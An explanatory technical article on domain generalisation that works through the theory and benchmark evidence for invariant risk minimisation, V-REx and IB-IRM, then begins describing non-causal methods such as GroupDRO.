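# Do non-causal domain generalisation methods (GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG, CORAL) beat causally motivated invariant methods?

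## Domain shift and the causal argument for invariant prediction

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. Each source is called a *domain* (or *environment* in many papers) and has its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. For example, one domain may hold photographs and another sketches of the same objects, or each domain may hold one hospital's records. The learner gets labelled examples from the training domains and no data from the test domain. In the related problem of unsupervised domain adaptation, it also gets unlabelled examples from the test domain.

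*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) collects published results for more than thirty domain generalisation methods. Some, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), come from the causal argument that a model that relies only on the causes of the label should keep its accuracy when the domain changes. Other methods do not come from this argument. GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss, Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, MLDG favours updates that carry over to a held-out training domain, and CORAL makes the means and covariances of learned features match across domains.

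In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) proposed a causally motivated method and compared it in an appendix with GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG and CORAL. They wrote that non-causal methods "can sometimes have better generalization accuracy" than causally motivated ones. Whether this is surprising depends on what the causal argument establishes, and for which test domains.

### Invariant and spurious features

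In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". They then used images from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at ten of the locations misclassified 19.06% of animal images taken there on other days and 41.04% of those from nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The ratio between the two error rates did not shrink, so the scenery was probably not the only difference; lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

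Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use cows for a thought experiment. Suppose most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows, and it will fail on a beach. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss:

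R_ERM(f) = (1/m) Σₑ Rᵉ(f)

Here f is the predictor, m is the number of training domains and Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss in domain e, which the learner estimates from that domain's examples.

If we group the pictures by country, we might find that 80% of the cow pictures show pasture in one country and 90% in another. The link between grass and the label is strong in both countries but not equally strong, while the shape of a cow is an equally good sign of a cow in both. Shape is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Grass is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label can change in a new domain. Shuffling all the pictures together removes the information about which country each came from, which is the evidence needed to distinguish shape from grass.

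To test a method, researchers train it on all domains but one and measure its accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this, leaving out each domain in turn (leave-one-domain-out testing).

### Structural causal models

The causal argument needs a precise account of what may change between domains. A structural causal model gives one equation for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Nᵢ)

The parents are the direct causes of Xᵢ, and the Nᵢ are independent random noise. No variable may cause itself through a chain of others. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Each domain is the same system under a different intervention.

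Arjovsky and colleagues work through a model with three variables, in which X₁ could represent exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ a symptom.

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

There are two training domains, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression of Y gives these coefficients:

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
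|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both domains. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. Its mean squared error is then below 1 in both training domains, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule Ŷ = X₁. But if X₂ equals one million in a new domain regardless of Y, the ERM prediction is off by roughly 900,000 or more, while the error of Ŷ = X₁ does not depend on X₂. Across all domains the model allows, Ŷ = X₁ is the only rule with a finite worst-case error.

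With the same numbers, ERM remains the more accurate rule if a test domain differs from the training domains only in σ² and σ² exceeds about 0.9. Ignoring the symptom improves accuracy when the mechanism behind the symptom changes, but reduces it when that mechanism stays the same.

### Why causes keep their relation to the label

P(Y | direct causes of Y), the distribution of the label given its direct causes, is the same in every domain, provided that no intervention acts directly on Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove the linear case in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Interventions on other variables replace those variables' equations but leave the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise unchanged, so the same values of the causes give the same distribution of Y. The conditional distribution can shift if the conditioning set omits a direct cause or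 replaces it with an indirect one.

Economists and philosophers have long discussed this idea as "autonomy" or "modularity", and *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) traces its first formal statement to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. In machine learning, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) bases it on the independence of a mechanism from its input, meaning that a shift in the distribution of a cause is no reason to expect a shift in how the cause produces its effect. Wong and colleagues give the example that the share of smokers differs between hospitals, but the relation between smoking and lung cancer need not. The 2012 paper also cautions that a rule fitted to a finite sample is accurate where training inputs were common, and may need adapting for a new population even if the true relation has not changed. This matters for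 trained networks because they are fitted to finite samples.

Peters and colleagues reasoned that if conditioning on the causes gives invariance, then invariance is evidence about causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the measured variables to see whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of residuals in all domains. It then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If each test has a false-rejection rate of at most α, the returned set contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − α, though it may well be empty. With a single domain there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. More domains and stronger interventions make it possible to rule out more subsets.

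### From finding causes to predicting in new domains

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, applied the idea to domain generalisation. They assume that some subset of the features has the same relation to the label in all training domains and in the test domain. Training data can refute this assumption for the training domains but cannot check whether it holds in the test domain. They doubt that anything nontrivial can be proved without an assumption of this sort.

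Given the assumption, regression on the invariant subset has the smallest worst-case error over all test distributions that preserve the relation. The result for average error is weaker. It covers a setting with one extra feature, Z = γY + noise, where the strength γ of the label's effect on Z varies at random between domains. If γ averages zero, the invariant predictor is at least as good in expectation as one fitted to the pooled data. If γ has a nonzero average, so that Z tends to vary with Y in the same direction across domains, the guarantee requires γ to vary enough between domains. A benchmark whose domains differ only mildly could therefore favour pooling without contradicting the theory.

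The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also differs from invariant causal prediction in that it may keep features that are not causes. Among the subsets that pass the invariance test, it chooses the one with the lowest validation error. Restricting a predictor to identified causes can work very badly. When all training domains are identical, for example, invariant causal prediction uses no features, whereas their method uses all of them.

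Images raise a further difficulty because the learner observes pixels rather than causes. Bing and colleagues start from the easier case, in which the learner observes the causes directly and interventions of any strength can act on all of them. In that case, only the causal predictor minimises worst-case error. Any other predictor differs from it at some setting of the causes, and an intervention that forces that setting adds the squared difference to that predictor's error. If the causes are latent and the learner sees only an unknown transformation of them, the complete map from pixels to label is still unique. However, infinitely many recodings of the latent variables produce the same map, so invariance alone does not identify the causes. This does not harm prediction, which depends only on the complete map. IRM and related methods are therefore built on the hope that a network could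 predict invariantly from pixels without a list of causes. But real datasets contain only a handful of domains, not interventions of every strength on every variable.

### What "causally motivated" describes

A method is causally motivated if its derivation starts from the claim that the label's causal mechanism stays the same across domains, and non-causal if it does not. Neither term describes which features a trained network uses. In *Domain Generalization*, a survey of causally motivated methods, Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) find that some use causal reasoning to generate extra training data, some to learn features, and some in the final classifier.

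The distinction is blurrier still in the mathematics. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider domains that differ in how strongly a hidden nuisance factor goes along with the label. They show that only three families of causal structure fit this description, and each has its own invariance:

| Structure | Example | What stays the same across domains |
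|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal (the label causes the features) | Eye disease and retinal photographs, with lighting that varies by clinic | Distribution of the invariant features given the label |
| Confounded descendant (the invariant features cause the label) | Disease and medical tests, with patient demographics that vary by hospital | Distribution of the label given the invariant features |
| Confounded outcome (a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance) | Helpfulness of product reviews, with writers' moods that vary by product | Distribution of the invariant features |

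Invariant causal prediction and IRM target the invariance in the middle row. CORAL matches feature means and covariances, which approximates the invariance in the bottom row, so its penalty suits that causal structure even though it has no causal derivation. It is wrong for the toxin example, where the distribution of the cause itself differs between domains. Wang and Veitch prove that data augmentation, another non-causal method, can also recover the best invariant predictor under any of the three structures. The altered copies of each example must cover every value of the nuisance factor and leave everything else unchanged, and some further conditions must hold. Practical augmentations don't fully meet these requirements, since changing the colour of a bird in a photograph, for example, may change its species.

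Behnam and Wang (2026) explain in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that imposing the anti-causal condition on data from a confounded-descendant structure, where it is the wrong choice, removes the signal that runs from the features to the label. Their method estimates from the data which condition to impose and reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on three standard image benchmarks.

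### Choosing hyperparameters

Researchers must choose each method's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the weight of an invariance penalty) without a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three procedures for choosing them.

*Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. In the toxin example, the same procedure using squared error instead of accuracy would always select ERM over the causal rule.

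For each hyperparameter setting, *leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains one model per training domain, with that domain held out. It averages the accuracies on the held-out domains, picks the best setting and retrains on all training domains. This assumes that training and test domains are drawn from the same distribution over domains. The real test domain stays hidden throughout, which distinguishes this procedure from leave-one-domain-out testing.

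*Oracle selection* picks hyperparameters by accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because domain generalisation does not allow the use of test-domain data, but they report it with a limit of twenty settings per algorithm and no early stopping. It can overstate a method's performance because it uses the test distribution, or understate it because twenty settings are few. Comparing a method tuned this way with ERM tuned on the training domains is invalid.

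### What "beat" can mean

Benchmark tables usually rank methods by accuracy averaged over test domains, whereas the worst-case theorems concern error in the least favourable domain. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 85.7% average accuracy for ERM, with 97.8% on photographs and 78.0% on cartoons. A method that gained two points on cartoons and lost three on photographs would have a lower average than ERM but higher accuracy on its worst domain.

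A method's lead also has to be large relative to the noise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits. They report each mean with its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the set of three repeats were run again. If two methods each have a standard error of 0.2 points, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.28 points, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that the leading method is better.

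## How invariant risk minimisation works, and where its guarantee stops

Invariant causal prediction chooses among measured variables, so it does not work on raw pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to learn suitable features from raw inputs. They split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor, written w∘Φ, applies Φ first and then w.

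### The two-level objective

IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every training domain at once:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training domain e

As before, Rᵉ is the expected loss in domain e, and w̄ is any competing classifier on the same features. The first line alone is ERM. The second line excludes features for which the best classifier differs between domains. If Φ keeps the grass in a picture, the best classifier relies on grass more in the country with more cows on pasture, so no single w is best in both countries. One w can be best in both if Φ discards the grass and keeps the animal's shape.

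For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), the constraint holds exactly when the average label for each feature value h, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every domain where h occurs.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for one choice of Φ requires a separate minimisation in each domain. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a solution to this exact problem also minimises the worst-case risk over all domains, including those outside the training set. The exact problem is difficult to solve for a deep network, so most experiments use an approximation called IRMv1.

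### The IRMv1 penalty

IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ]

In this version Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a "dummy" classifier, a single number that multiplies the prediction and stays at 1.0. ∇_{w|w=1.0} is the derivative with respect to w at that value, which measures how quickly the loss in domain e would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the derivative is zero and the loss is convex, 1.0 is the best multiplier for that domain. The penalty squares the derivative, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight, so IRMv1 is the same as ERM when λ = 0.

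A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and the best classifier for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because, in the toxin example, it jumps at the point where the predictor stops using the symptom, and it approaches zero as the representation gives the symptom more and more weight. They fixed w because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, without changing its predictions.

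The toxin example shows how the penalty works. With squared error, the derivative in each domain is 2E[(Φ − Y)Φ]. For the ERM rule, with weights 1/16 on the toxin and 15/16 on the symptom, it equals +0.59 in the domain with σ² = 10 and −0.59 in the domain with σ² = 20. ERM selects this rule because the two derivatives sum to zero. IRMv1 penalises the sum of their squares, which adds 0.69λ to the objective. For the causal rule Ŷ = X₁, both derivatives are zero. The only other linear rule with this property is Ŷ = 0, which has twice the error.

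The causal rule has a total error of 30 over the two domains, compared with about 1.9 for the ERM rule, so IRMv1 ranks the causal rule higher only if λ exceeds about 41.

### V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. V-REx compares the losses themselves:

minimise over θ: Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β Var(R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ))

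Here θ is the network's weights, Rₑ(θ) is the loss in training domain e, m is the number of training domains, and Var is the variance of the m losses. β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty, and β = 0 gives ERM. A network that relies on grass has a lower loss in the country where grass is the more reliable sign of a cow. Equalising the losses pushes the network to rely less on grass, even though this raises its loss in that country.

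Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, equal losses are enough to identify the causal rule if the training domains include three distinct interventions on each input variable. They also assume that the inputs include all the causes of the label and that the label is equally predictable at every input.

V-REx can select a non-causal rule when the label is noisier in some domains than in others. In the toxin example, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The ERM rule has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96, so its total error and variance are both lower, and V-REx selects it over the causal rule for every value of β. IRM avoids this problem because the best classifier on X₁ is the same at both noise levels. In Krueger and colleagues' synthetic tasks with unequal noise, IRM succeeded and V-REx performed poorly.

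### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They constructed it as follows:

1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with probability 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

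Shape is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. Because some labels are flipped, even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly matches the final label only 75% of the time.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Predict from colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this task, ten times per method. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx with the same hyperparameters.

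| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM learned mostly colour. Its training accuracy is above the 85% average that the colour rule achieves, so the network had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of a network that never saw colour. The gap between IRM and V-REx is small compared with the standard deviation of the IRM runs, which was 2.5 points.

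These results depend on oracle selection. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM hyperparameters to maximise the lowest accuracy across the training and test domains, and chose those for ERM arbitrarily. The experiment therefore shows that some setting of IRMv1 ignores colour, but not that a researcher would find that setting without test data. With training-domain validation, ERM, IRM and V-REx all score about 52% on average across the three domains.

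Colored MNIST also does not sharply separate causal from non-causal methods. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features within each class across domains could in principle solve the task equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in all domains.

Krueger and colleagues made three harder versions, in which the training domains also differ in the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three. To check whether poor hyperparameters explained this, they tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance, while V-REx did in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions, so good settings were rare for V-REx too.

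### How many domains IRM needs

IRM can reject a spurious feature only if its relation to the label varies between the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a linear representation Φ satisfies the IRM constraint in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains, it satisfies the constraint in all domains. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. With 100 inputs and 50 features, the guarantee requires more than 52 training domains.

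"Invariant Risk Minimization" calls its bound on the number of training domains pessimistic, and IRM needed far fewer in the paper's experiments. One experiment enlarged the toxin example to ten causes and ten effects and used three training domains. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the task. The paper also reports a failed attempt to prove a similar theorem for non-linear representations.

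Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training domains IRM needs in a model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, while the averages of the dₑ spurious features differ between domains. All features have normal distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from each of E training domains. If the observed input is a linear function of these features, the best solution of the IRM problem is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if E > dₑ. With dₑ or fewer training domains, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

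For example, suppose there are two spurious features, grass and blue sky, with equal noise. For cows, grass averages 3 and blue sky 1 in the first domain, while grass averages 1 and blue sky 3 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature is more informative in one domain than in the other, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both domains. The sum therefore passes the IRM test even though both features are scenery. If a third domain is added in which both features average 1 for cows, the sum and every other combination of the two fail the test.

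Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor. This requires that the surviving combination of spurious features is a strong enough signal, which is more likely when spurious features far outnumber domains. A model tested on PACS trains on only three domains, and photographs and sketches probably differ in many more than two respects. Colored MNIST is an unusually favourable case for invariant risk minimisation because it has two training domains and only one spurious feature.

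For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies on spurious features yet incurs almost no penalty. It uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all features, as ERM would, everywhere else. The penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall outside the first region, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, nearly every example falls outside that region and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features have also reversed their relation to the label, the predictor's error can exceed 97%. If the training domains cover the possible test domains well enough to prevent this, ERM should do about as well as IRM. The same results hold for V-REx.

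This theorem shows that a bad predictor can score well under the IRMv1 objective, but gradient descent may not find that predictor. A real network might extend the invariant rule to new inputs because that is the smoother function. In that case, the success would come from the network and its training rather than from the IRM guarantee.

### A zero penalty without invariance

Even with enough domains, IRMv1 can accept a predictor that the two-level problem would reject. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The "shape" bit differs from the label at the same rate in every domain, while the rate for the "colour" bit varies between domains. They use the true probabilities, so there is no sampling error.

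Exact IRM and the limit of IRMv1 for very large λ give the same predictor, which uses only shape, at the error rates of the original Colored MNIST (25% for shape, and 10% and 20% for colour in the two training domains). They give different predictors if shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time. The losses in the table are half the mean squared error.

| | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, λ → ∞ |
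|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when shape indicates +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss with colour wrong 20% of the time (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss with colour wrong 25% of the time (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss with colour wrong 90% of the time (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and has a higher test loss, because its penalty checks only one overall multiplier per domain. When both bits indicate +1, the true average label is 0.95 in one training domain and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. When the bits disagree, the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low in both. Scaling up all outputs would help in the second case and hurt in the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. Exact IRM allows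 a separate correction for each output value, so it detects both errors.

Adding training domains does not help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. However, all three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so all are 90% accurate in every domain. IRMv1's error here is in its confidence, which an accuracy benchmark would not measure. The effect was also weaker in trained networks. On the matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 did clearly worse only in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

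Finite samples cause a further difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. After that change, only a useless predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly. So λ must be large enough to keep the model from relying on the spurious feature, but small enough that sampling noise doesn't push the model towards the zero predictor. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

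*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results that look like this collapse. With one of two optimisation procedures, IRMv1 had training and test losses of 0.69 on two variants of Colored MNIST, the same as a model that gives each class a 50% probability for every image.

If two features are both invariant, even exact IRM picks the one with the lower training loss, which may be the worse choice in a test domain where that feature's distribution has changed.

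### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Modern image networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. With squared error, a perfect fit means Φ(X) = Y for each example. Every term (Φ − Y)Φ in the derivative is then zero, so the penalty is zero too, whichever features the network used to fit the data.

With cross-entropy the penalty approaches zero without reaching it. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 and let k = Y·Φ(X), which is large when the network is confidently right. The derivative of the loss for one example is −k/(1 + eᵏ), or about −0.0005 at k = 10. The V-REx penalty also shrinks, because losses that are all close to zero have a variance close to zero. Once a network has fitted the training set, both penalties are close to zero whether it recognises cows or recognises pasture and has memorised the exceptions.

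In a dialogue at the end of the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance could help with over-parameterised models. They describe a problem with fewer examples than inputs, in which the causal rule needs very large weights and the spurious rule only small ones. Ordinary training favours small weights and so learns the spurious rule, whereas a method that looks for invariance should detect that the causal rule is stable. This requires a penalty that differs between the two rules, but the IRMv1 penalty is the same for both when they fit the training data perfectly.

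Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond IRMv1. In a simple classification setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data with a margin, however small, fails to be invariant. They also give an algorithm that provably learns an invariant classifier in the same setting by not fitting all the data. They confirmed the pattern in simulations and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. The causally motivated penalties may therefore have little influence on the final model in benchmarks where every method trains a large network to nearly zero training error.

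Some variants of IRM try to reduce overfitting directly. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes a Bayesian version by Lin and colleagues (2022), which replaces the single estimate of the best classifier with a distribution over classifiers, so that the penalty accounts for uncertainty in that estimate when data are scarce. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training domains to imitate a more diverse set of domains, and reports improvements for over-parameterised networks. These methods can reduce overfitting to the training domains, but they cannot identify a spurious feature whose relation to the label never varied in training.

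### When IRM should have an advantage

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) responded to the finding that IRM does no better than ERM on standard image benchmarks. They argue that IRM has an advantage when P(Y | X), the distribution of the label given the whole input, varies strongly between domains, for example because a hidden factor affects both. People labelled the standard image datasets by looking at the pictures, and similar people would give the same picture the same label in any domain, so P(Y | X) hardly varies and in theory IRM has little to correct. Arjovsky and colleagues had made a similar point in their dialogue, where they expect ERM to have a good chance of predicting human annotations successfully.

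The reply explains why IRM and ERM tie on image benchmarks, but it also means that IRM is useful for fewer problems. IRM has also shown little benefit outside images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing robustness when text comes from several sources, cites a 2021 study of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM gained little over ERM. Its advantage depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was.

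### IB-IRM and other repairs

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied the case where the invariant features are fully informative, meaning they contain all the information about the label that the input holds. They regard most human-labelled datasets as examples of this case. Colored MNIST is different because, after the random flips, colour carries information about the final label that shape does not.

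Suppose a shape bit always determines the label and a colour bit usually agrees with it. Any linear classifier that gives shape more weight than colour makes no training errors. No classifier can do better in any domain, so all of these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint for the error rate, including those that use colour. Adding more training domains of the same kind does not rule them out. If the colour variable takes a much larger value in a test domain than in training, it can outweigh shape and reverse the prediction.

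Their method, IB-IRM, adds an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on features that carry more information than the prediction needs:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ]

The first two terms are IRMv1. Var(Φ) is the variance of the network's output, a convenient substitute for its entropy. The weight of the bottleneck is γ ≥ 0. In the two-bit example, shape and colour together have more entropy than shape alone but predict the label no better, so the bottleneck removes colour.

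Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that, in linear models with fully informative features, the exact form of IB-IRM succeeds even if the spurious features move outside their training range, whereas IRM and ERM fail. It also keeps IRM's guarantee for linear regression with partially informative features, but that guarantee still requires more than twice as many training domains as input dimensions. If the invariant features leave a gap between the two classes in training, many boundaries fit equally well, and no algorithm can guarantee the right answer for test examples in the gap.

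In one of their synthetic tests with fully informative features, the error rate with three training domains was 0.42 for ERM, 0.45 for IRM, and 0.00 for both IB-IRM and ERM with the bottleneck alone. With six training domains, IB-IRM's error rose to 0.43, while that of ERM with the bottleneck was only 0.02. The improvement on this test therefore came from the bottleneck, which is not derived from causal reasoning, and adding the invariance penalty sometimes cancelled the improvement.

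Other repairs change how the invariance condition is used in training. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) returns to the two-level problem and proposes BLOC-IRM, which makes the separate domains' classifiers agree on a single one. This addresses the difficulty of optimisation, but the paper also notes that in some settings the optimal invariant predictor cannot be reached and IRM can do worse than ERM. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* replaces the IRM condition with a different one. On the second of its Colored MNIST variants, the new method had a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the better of two IRMv1 versions and 0.24 for a reference model. On the first, the gain was smaller, from 0.69 to 0.64. Neither method changes the number of domains needed to expose a spurious feature.

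### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what a predictor must satisfy to be optimal in every domain, given only a few training domains. They assume that the training domains together cover all values of the causal features, and that inputs which look the same have the same label probabilities. Two conditions are then necessary:

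- The predictor is optimal in every training domain.
- The representation keeps all the information in the input about the invariant features, whatever else it keeps.

If the second condition fails, no classifier on top of the representation can be optimal in every domain. Even if both conditions hold, success is not guaranteed. A guarantee requires that the predictor be optimal in every training domain and that one of three further conditions hold: the representation contains only invariant information, the training domains cover every combination of causal and spurious features, or the predictor stays optimal under all transformations of the input that preserve the invariant features. Nobody can verify these conditions with few training domains. A method that tries to satisfy one of them may make success more likely, but it may also violate a necessary condition and make success impossible.

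By this analysis, IRM does no harm, because its constraint conflicts with neither necessary condition, but it is weak, because its theory relies on diverse training domains. If the domains covered every combination of features, any predictor optimal in all of them would generalise, including one found by ERM. V-REx can break the first condition when the lowest achievable loss differs between domains, as in the toxin example. IB-IRM can break the second when domains are few, because the smallest representation that fits them may keep an easy feature such as texture and discard a harder one such as shape.

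Vuong and colleagues tested the argument about IB-IRM on PACS by increasing the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100. Average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. This is consistent with the argument, because sketches lack the colour and texture that a network can use in the other three domains. IB-IRM's repair therefore depends on the bottleneck keeping the invariant features while it removes redundant spurious ones, and we cannot confirm from the training data that it does.

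They also proposed their own method, subspace representation alignment (SRA). It matches features across domains only among examples that receive the same prediction, so that differences in label proportions between domains do not distort the features. The table gives average accuracy over five image datasets, with and without SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps.

| Method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
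|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 65.4% |
| V-REx | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| IB-IRM | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| SRA | 64.6% | 67.9% |

DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%, accounts for 1.4 points of IRM's 1.7-point shortfall. Without SWAD, SRA has the best average, but IRM is more accurate on VLCS and IB-IRM is more accurate on OfficeHome. With SWAD, SRA leads on all five datasets.

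SWAD improves every method in the table by at least 2.5 points, more than the largest gap between any penalty and ERM. Vuong and colleagues suggest, as an unproven intuition, that averaging many versions of a network helps it keep more of the invariant information, which would support the second necessary condition. Their theory assumes unlimited data in each training domain, so it does not cover the case in which a network memorises a finite training set and the penalty vanishes.

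## How GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG and CORAL work

Compared with ordinary training, GroupDRO changes how much each domain counts, Mixup changes the examples, MLDG changes the direction of the updates, and CORAL changes the features. Only MLDG was designed for domain generalisation. The best-known version of GroupDRO handles known groups within a single dataset, Mixup is a general technique for training classifiers, and CORAL comes from unsupervised domain adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented versions of all four that train on several domains. They note that each algorithm assumes a different kind of invariance across domains, and that nobody can test these assumptions in advance.

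### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst group of examples instead of the average loss. The version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*:

minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and R_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Every training example needs a group label, but test examples do not.

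GroupDRO assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The loss on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst-group loss. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss on every such mixture.

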